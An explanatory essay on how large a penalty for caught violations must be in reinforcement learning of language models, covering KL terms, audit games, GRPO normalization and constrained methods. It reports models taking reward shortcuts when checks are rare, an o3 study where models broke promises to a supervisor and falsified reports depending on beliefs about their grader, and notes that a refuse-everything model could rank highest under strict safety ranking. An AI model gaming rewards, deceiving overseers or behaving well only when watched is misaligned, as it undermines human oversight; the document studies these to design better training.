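Many programs that train language models also pull the model back toward a reference model, usually its own earlier version. They maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference. Let r̄(a) be the average reward for action a. The program then maximizes

Σ π(a) r̄(a) − β Σ π(a) ln(π(a) / π_ref(a)),

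where the probabilities π(a) must add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so r̄(a) − β ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) has the same value for every action. Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) × exp(r̄(a)/β).

The shortcut has an average reward of 1 − qF and honest work 0. The best policy therefore multiplies the reference model's odds of taking the shortcut by exp((1 − qF)/β). The penalty's own part of this, the suppression factor, is exp(−qF/β). With q = 0.01, β = 0.1 and a reference model that takes the shortcut 1% of the time:

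| F | Suppression factor | Factor including the gain | Final probability of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 20,000 | 99.5% |
| 100 | 0.000045 | 1 | 1% |
| 200 | 0.000000002 | 0.000045 | 0.00005% |

If a program clips a penalty of 100 to 1, the suppression factor rises from 0.000045 to 0.90, and the final policy almost always takes the shortcut. A penalty of 100 only cancels the gain and leaves the model's policy unchanged. A smaller β magnifies the gain and the penalty equally, so it does not change which is larger.

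Since q and F appear only as a product, Becker's exchange holds exactly for the best policy. But the formula describes only that policy, and training reaches it only if the penalized behavior is caught often enough. Normalization also changes which policy is best. If the program divides the rewards by s but keeps β the same, the suppression factor is exp(−qF/(sβ)), which levels off as F increases because s increases too.

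### When the auditor learns too

Up to this point, q has been a number that the designer chooses. Agarwal and colleagues train the auditor as well, so q depends on the auditor's own rewards. In their simplest model, the solver gains g from a violation and loses F when an audit catches it. It is indifferent between honesty and violation when qF = g. The auditor earns c for a catch, loses f for a false alarm and pays a for every audit. It is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when the share of honest answers is (c − a)/(c + f). At the equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour,

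q = g / F and honest share = (c − a) / (c + f).

Raising the penalty cuts the checking rate by the same factor and leaves the violation rate unchanged. With g = 1, c = 1, a = 0.1 and f = 0.5, raising F from 2 to 200 cuts checking from 50% of answers to 0.5%, but 40% of answers are still violations. If the solver violated less often, checking would no longer be worthwhile, so the auditor would stop and violations would return. Becker's enforcer avoids this by committing to a checking rate in advance.

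Game theorists call this the "paradox of penalties". Agarwal and colleagues note that in laboratory experiments, higher punishments did reduce inspection, but offenders responded to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts. The equilibrium is also generally unstable for learning systems, which may circle around it instead of settling. Agarwal and colleagues therefore let a controller change the rewards during training, choosing among eight sets based on how well the two models perform together.

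In the experiment, one 7-billion-parameter model, the solver, writes a program or abstains, and a second, the auditor, writes a test intended to break the program or abstains. With one plausible set of rewards held fixed throughout training, the auditor abstained 99.7% of the time in a check midway through. This would be expected from the theoretical model once the solver's answers improve.

With the controller, wrong programs fell from 62% of all answers to 29%, about 52% below the best of the main baselines. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, wrong programs made up 57% of answers, compared with 84% for a baseline with fixed rewards of 0 and 1. Much of the reduction came from abstaining, and the model solved fewer LiveCodeBench problems than that baseline. But the abstentions were selective. When the researchers forced the solver to attempt every validation problem,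 it failed 86% of those it would have skipped, compared with 58% overall. Each method had only one training run.

The solver's penalty for a caught error was 0.4, 1 or 1.8, depending on the set of rewards. The training algorithm did not preserve these sizes, because it was GRPO with normalized groups of eight and no KL term. In a group where every answer is either correct or caught, all three penalties give identical advantages. They differ only when a third outcome is present. Suppose four answers are correct and earn 1, two abstain and earn 0.1, and the auditor catches the other two:

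| Penalty for a caught error | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of abstaining | Advantage of a caught error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +0.96 | −0.54 | −1.37 |
| 1 | +0.88 | −0.21 | −1.55 |
| 1.8 | +0.81 | +0.02 | −1.64 |

Making the penalty 4.5 times as large strengthens the push against a caught error by only a fifth. The larger penalty mainly makes abstaining look better.

The equilibrium formula assumes a solver that responds to the raw size of F. By the calculation for groups of eight, GRPO training would discourage shortcuts only if at least a quarter of them were checked, even with an unlimited penalty. With F = 200, the checking rate that balances the game would therefore be at least 25%, instead of the 0.5% the formula gives.

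## Ways to make a penalty decisive

A penalty is decisive when the policy that earns the most reward avoids the violation. The necessary size depends on how much reward the agent can gain from a violation, and a designer can often calculate it in advance. It is usually far below 1,000,000. It is often harder to get a penalty of that size through the training program without clipping or normalization shrinking it.

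### How large a penalty has to be

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, studied tasks in which every action has a fixed result and a violation, such as a robot falling over, is final. After a violation, the agent receives −F at every step forever. Some earlier states already make a violation inevitable, like that of a car too close to a pedestrian to brake in time. Suppose the violation follows within H steps of entering such a state, and ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max. At best, an unsafe action then earns r_max for H steps and −F ever after, for a total of

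(r_max(1 − γ^H) − Fγ^H) / (1 − γ).

At worst, a safe action leads to r_min forever, which adds up to r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action therefore always wins if

F > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

A single penalty of F/(1 − γ) at the moment of the violation has the same effect. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound gives:

| Steps until the violation (H) | Sufficient F per step | Equivalent single penalty |
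|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,100 |

The required penalty grows with the delay because discounting shrinks late penalties. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) similarly proves that, with a penalty above a finite threshold, the best policy also maximizes reward under a ban on failure. The threshold depends on the longest time to failure, the rewards and the discount factor. The result extends to failures from which the agent can recover.

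Thomas and colleagues built the bound into a program that learns a model of its environment and recalculates F from the rewards it has received. On four simulated robots, the program performed as well as or better than several other safe-learning methods, with a fraction of the violations. When the researchers set F by hand, larger values reduced violations but slowed learning of the task.

When outcomes are random, the penalty may have to be very large, because two actions can differ only slightly in risk. If one action leads to a violation 10% of the time and another, which earns 1 more unit of reward, does so 10.1% of the time, the penalty has to exceed 1,000 to make the first action better. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random outcomes in an appendix, but its condition cannot hold under their own definitions, because it requires one probability, after discounting, to exceed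 another that is at least as large.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) deals with this by assuming a margin. In its model, an AI agent can ask for guidance and a human can step in, at costs per step of c_ask and c_over. Every unsafe policy must lead to a violation with probability at least η. A safe policy then loses at most (c_ask + c_over)/(1 − γ), and an unsafe one loses at least η times the penalty, so a penalty above

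(c_ask + c_over) / ((1 − γ)η)

makes every best policy safe. With a combined cost of 0.1, γ = 0.99 and η = 0.01, that is 1,000. Halving η doubles it.

### The Minmax penalty and Becker's multiplier

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive a bound for tasks that always end, either safely or in an unsafe state. They call it the Minmax penalty:

min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D/C}.

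R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards. D, the diameter, is the largest expected number of steps before the task ends, over all starting states and policies. C, the controllability, measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. It is the smallest difference between any two policies' chances of ending safely, with each pair compared from the starting state where their chances differ most. Under this definition, C is zero whenever two different policies are equally safe from every starting state, so the formula makes sense only if C leaves out such pairs.

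If the reward for ending in an unsafe state is below the Minmax penalty, the best policy has the lowest possible chance of ending there. This is because an unsafe policy can gain at most (R_max − R_min) × D in ordinary rewards but raises the chance of the penalty by at least C.

Rare checks make C small. Suppose a violation has consequences only when a check catches it, so the unsafe end state is "caught". A model that takes the shortcut ends there with probability q, and an honest one never does. C is the smallest difference between any two policies, so it is at most q. The penalty must therefore be at least (R_max − R_min) × D/q, which is Becker's multiplier 1/q times the most that a violation could gain. In the running example, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the task takes one step, so the Minmax penalty at q = 0.01 is −100. For a 50-step task with the same per-step reward range, it is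 −5,000.

Some milder penalties also make the best policy safe, although Nangue Tasse and colleagues claim that none do. In the running example, a reward of −99.5 for a caught shortcut gives the shortcut an expected value of 0.99 − 0.995 = −0.005, which is less than the value of honest work.

C and D are hard to measure, so in practice their program estimates the penalty as the lowest value estimate it has seen minus the highest. They tested this on three tasks:

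- In a grid with lava, where a quarter of moves went in a random direction, fixed penalties between 0 and −5 showed the trade-off. Small ones left the agent unsafe, and large ones slowed learning. The estimated penalty struck a good balance, and it grew as moves became more random.
- In a harder task, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Agents trained with three standard methods, two of which set the allowed violations to zero, still collided often. The estimated penalty cut collisions dramatically, at the cost of somewhat lower returns.
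- In a third task, with a single large obstacle, random disturbances made little difference to safety.

The estimate leaves out the factor 1/C, so it would fail when checks are rare. In the running example, value estimates stay between 0 and 1 because the agent can always do honest work for 0. The estimated penalty therefore never falls below −1, and at q = 0.01 the shortcut is still worth +0.98. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also treat all unsafe states as equally bad, so their method provides no marginal deterrence.

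In all these results a finite penalty is enough, and the two experiments that varied its size found that exceeding it costs learning time.

### Normalizing rewards and costs separately

A sufficient penalty still has to survive normalization. GRPO normally adds the penalty to the reward first and normalizes the sum. The alternative is to give each answer two scores, a reward R and a cost that is 1 for a caught violation and 0 otherwise. The program normalizes each score within the group and only then applies a weight w to the cost:

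Â = Z_R − w × Z_cost.

Take the earlier group of eight maths answers, with four right, three wrong and one caught:

| F or w | Gap between right and wrong, sum first | Caught answer, sum first | Gap between right and wrong, separate | Caught answer, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | −1.98 | 2 | −3.65 |
| 10 | 0.28 | −2.62 | 2 | −27.5 |
| 100 | 0.03 | −2.65 | 2 | −266 |

With separate normalization, a larger weight strengthens the push against the caught answer without erasing the difference between right and wrong ones.

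Separate normalization also roughly restores Becker's exchange. In the running example, with half of eight answers taking the shortcut, the gains push the one-parameter model toward the shortcut by 0.5 per group. At a checking rate of q = 0.01, the penalty pushes it away by 0.0075 × w on average, so training discourages the shortcut once w exceeds about 67. When only one of the eight answers takes the shortcut, w has to exceed 100, which is exactly 1/q. At q = 0.0001, the two thresholds are about 6,600 and 10,000. Under ordinary GRPO, no penalty would be enough at either checking rate. But separate normalization does not make catches more frequent, so the updates remain as noisy as before.

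*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) uses this form and lets the program learn the weights. Instead of guessing F, the designer specifies a target, such as violations in at most 1% of episodes. The program raises a cost's weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, while the measured rate is above the target and lowers it when the rate is below.

Their multipliers pass through a softmax, so the weights on the reward and all the costs add up to 1. This creates a new cap, because no weight can exceed 1. If the cost should count 100 times as much as the reward, the weights are 100/101 and 1/101. In the group above, the caught answer then gets −2.63 and the gap between right and wrong shrinks to 0.02, almost the same as under ordinary GRPO. Unlike in ordinary GRPO, the small reward weight also applies to groups without a catch, so gains and penalties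 keep their ratio. The drawback is that the reward has about 1% of its usual weight in every group, although Adam can partly make up for this by rescaling the updates.

Rare checks also lower the measured violation rate. If a check catches 1% of violations, a model that commits one violation in every episode has a measured rate of 1% and meets a 1% target. The designer has to multiply the target by q, the fraction of violations caught, or weight each caught violation by 1/q.

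Girgis and colleagues compared the two orders of calculation in three settings. In one, a grid with lava tiles and a battery that runs down, normalizing the sum drove violations close to zero even when the learned weights were small. With fixed weights, a lava weight of 0.01 already had nearly the full effect. Adding before normalizing can therefore exaggerate a small penalty as well as cap a large one. With separate normalization, violations settled near the permitted 1% and changed gradually as the weights changed.

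The second setting was a driving benchmark. A model with 3 billion parameters had to plan routes with targets of 99% for avoiding collisions it caused, staying in the drivable area and driving in the right direction. The overall score runs from 0 to 1:

| Training | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes | Stayed in drivable area, real scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 | 78.9% |
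| GRPO, fixed equal weights, sum first | 0.445 | 0.347 | 62.5% |
| GRPO, learned weights, sum first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 88.7% |
| GRPO, learned weights, separate | 0.774 | 0.516 | 92.8% |
| PPO, learned weights | 0.737 | 0.536 | 89.1% |

Learned weights made the largest difference, and separate normalization added to it. But no method came close to the 99% target for staying in the drivable area, so specifying a target does not guarantee meeting it. In the third setting, school mathematics, the largest model answered 88.7% of problems correctly with separate normalization and 73.1% without it. The PPO version reached 89.1%. The program could check every episode in all three settings, so Girgis and colleagues did not test rare penalties.

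Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, also normalize each reward separately within the group and then normalize the weighted sum over the whole batch. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with a reward between −3 and 3 for correct calls and a reward of 0 or 1 for the right output format. Averages over five runs were:

| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
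|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Dropping the division preserves the size of a penalty, but it also preserves every other difference in scale. The model trained without it never learned the format. One likely reason is that the correctness reward had six times the range and dominated the updates. A designer who removes the division when combining several rewards has to choose their scales carefully.

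### Ending the episode, blocking the action and ranking safety first

Other methods depend less on the size of the penalty. The simplest is to end the episode when a check catches a violation, so that the agent loses all later rewards. If the agent earns 1 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, it loses about 100 in discounted reward. Reward clipping does not reduce this loss because each reward is within the clipping range. But if the check catches a violation with probability q = 0.01, the expected loss is only about 1, which is just enough to cancel a gain of 1 from the violation.

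Ending the episode works as a penalty only if the agent would have earned reward afterwards. In an example by Nangue Tasse and colleagues, an agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches an end state, and the unsafe end state is closer than the goal. Without an extra penalty, the best policy goes straight to the unsafe state because that ends the negative rewards soonest. A language model that writes a single answer has no later rewards to lose. Ending episodes early also deprives the agent of practice in recovering from mistakes.

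An action filter, or shield, blocks or corrects an unsafe action before it takes effect. It needs no penalty, but it has to recognize violations in advance and check every action, so it loses the savings from checking only rarely. Some filters plan a safe replacement, which Thomas and colleagues note can be too slow for real-time robot control. If the filter's interventions do not affect the reward, the model may keep selecting unsafe actions and take them once the filter is removed.

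A designer can also rank safety strictly above reward, as an infinite penalty would, so that reward only decides between equally safe options. If the designer applies this ranking literally, the slightest difference in risk outweighs any gain in usefulness, and a model that refuses every task may rank highest.

One approximation sets the whole reward to zero after any violation. Girgis and colleagues tried this on the driving task by using the benchmark's overall score, which works that way, as GRPO's reward. The model scored 0.612 on real scenes, down from 0.651 before reinforcement learning. They explain that such a reward carries no information about partial progress once any rule is broken.

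Liu and colleagues had more success with a milder version. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems correctly and, as a lower priority, to keep its answers under 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect, because the length reward was much easier to earn than the correctness reward. They then gave the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

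Liu and colleagues could check every answer. If a designer's check instead catches shortcuts with probability q = 0.01, and the only penalty is withholding the task reward when one is caught, a shortcut still has an expected reward of 0.99, because nothing compensates for the cases the check misses.

### Making caught cases more common

When checks take little effort in a simulator, the designer can make them frequent there and correct for the added frequency afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) does this for events such as failures in a telephone or data network. If an event's true probability is ε and the simulator produces it with probability ε̂, the program weights cases with the event by ε/ε̂ and the others by (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂), which keeps the average the same as it would be at the true probability.

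In the running example, raising the checking rate from 0.01 to 0.5 gives caught shortcuts a weight of 0.02 and uncaught ones a weight of 1.98. A caught shortcut then counts as −199 × 0.02 = −3.98 and an uncaught one as +1.98. The average is still −1, but the standard deviation falls from 19.9 to 3. With q = 0.0001 and F = 20,000, raising the checking rate to 0.5 reduces the standard deviation from 200 to 3. The method replaces a rare, severe penalty with a frequent, mild one, which clipping and normalization distort much less.

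Frank and colleagues had their program set the simulated probability. In a network linking ten cities, each link really failed about once in 1,460 days, and the program ended up simulating a failure about once in 54. Its estimates of the network's value converged quickly, while those of an ordinary method were erratic and converged slowly. However, they only estimated the value of a fixed policy and did not train a better one. The method also requires knowing the true probability, and the events must not depend on the agent's actions, which allows for random checks but rules out checks that target suspicious behaviour.

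If every check needs human labour, raising q in training brings back the labour that a severe penalty was supposed to save. The extra checks may be worth it, since each tenfold increase in the audit rate at constant qF added 3.9 percentage points to the win rate in the audit experiment by Wang and colleagues.

Training repeatedly on shortcuts that a check has already caught can make the penalty outweigh the gains without new checks. If clipping turns a caught shortcut's reward from −199 into −1, 100 copies of it total −100, which outweighs a gain of 1 from each of 99 uncaught shortcuts. This fails if the penalty arrives as a separate reward, because the gain of 1 and the clipped penalty of −1 cancel in every copy. Repetition also adds no information, so the model may learn to avoid the few repeated answers without giving up the shortcut. Old cases bring the problems of stale data too, such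 as further lowering the probability of answers that have already become rare.

### Announcing a penalty

All these methods act through training. A developer could also state in a prompt that the penalty for a violation is 1,000,000 and hope that the threat deters the model, as it would deter Becker's offender. Clipping and normalization do not apply to text in a prompt, but the threat can work only if the model's beliefs about rewards affect its behaviour.

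For some models, it does. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. In one set, the program that grades the model rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, the two preferences are reversed. Each copy then did a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although breaking the promise would let it finish:

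| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A test in which the model could falsify reports showed a similar pattern. More reinforcement learning seems to have made the model more responsive to beliefs about its grader, and an announced penalty can deter a model only if it responds to such beliefs.

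The experiment provides little evidence about severe penalties, however, because Højmark and colleagues never varied the size of a penalty or the chance of being caught. A threat of 1,000,000 may work no better than a threat of 1. The tasks mostly involved coding, and released models also go through safety training. Højmark and colleagues instilled the beliefs through further training rather than a prompt, because a model may disbelieve a preference stated in a prompt or treat it as a test. An announced penalty of 1,000,000 invites both reactions. A model that behaves well only because it expects to be graded also has no reason to do so when it believes that nobody is checking.

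*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests something closer to an announced penalty. Language models chose between truthful and distorted reports under different audit rules. When the prompt listed the expected payoff of each report, they almost always chose the report with the highest one. When the prompt only described the audit rule, they chose the truthful report much less often, even where it had the highest expected payoff. Announcing q and F may therefore achieve little unless the prompt also states the expected payoffs that follow from them. The models made single choices with no real reward at stake.

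Evidence from people suggests that a penalty can even backfire. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) cites a study of daycare centres in which fining parents for late pickups made them late more often, apparently because they treated the fine as a price. It also says that earlier research had not systematically tested whether deterrence, respect for legitimate authority or social norms best explain when language models follow rules.

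A developer could try to make the threat credible by announcing penalties during training and then imposing them. But if the program clips penalties to −1, announced penalties of 1 and 1,000,000 both produce a reward of −1, so the rewards don't teach the model to treat them differently.
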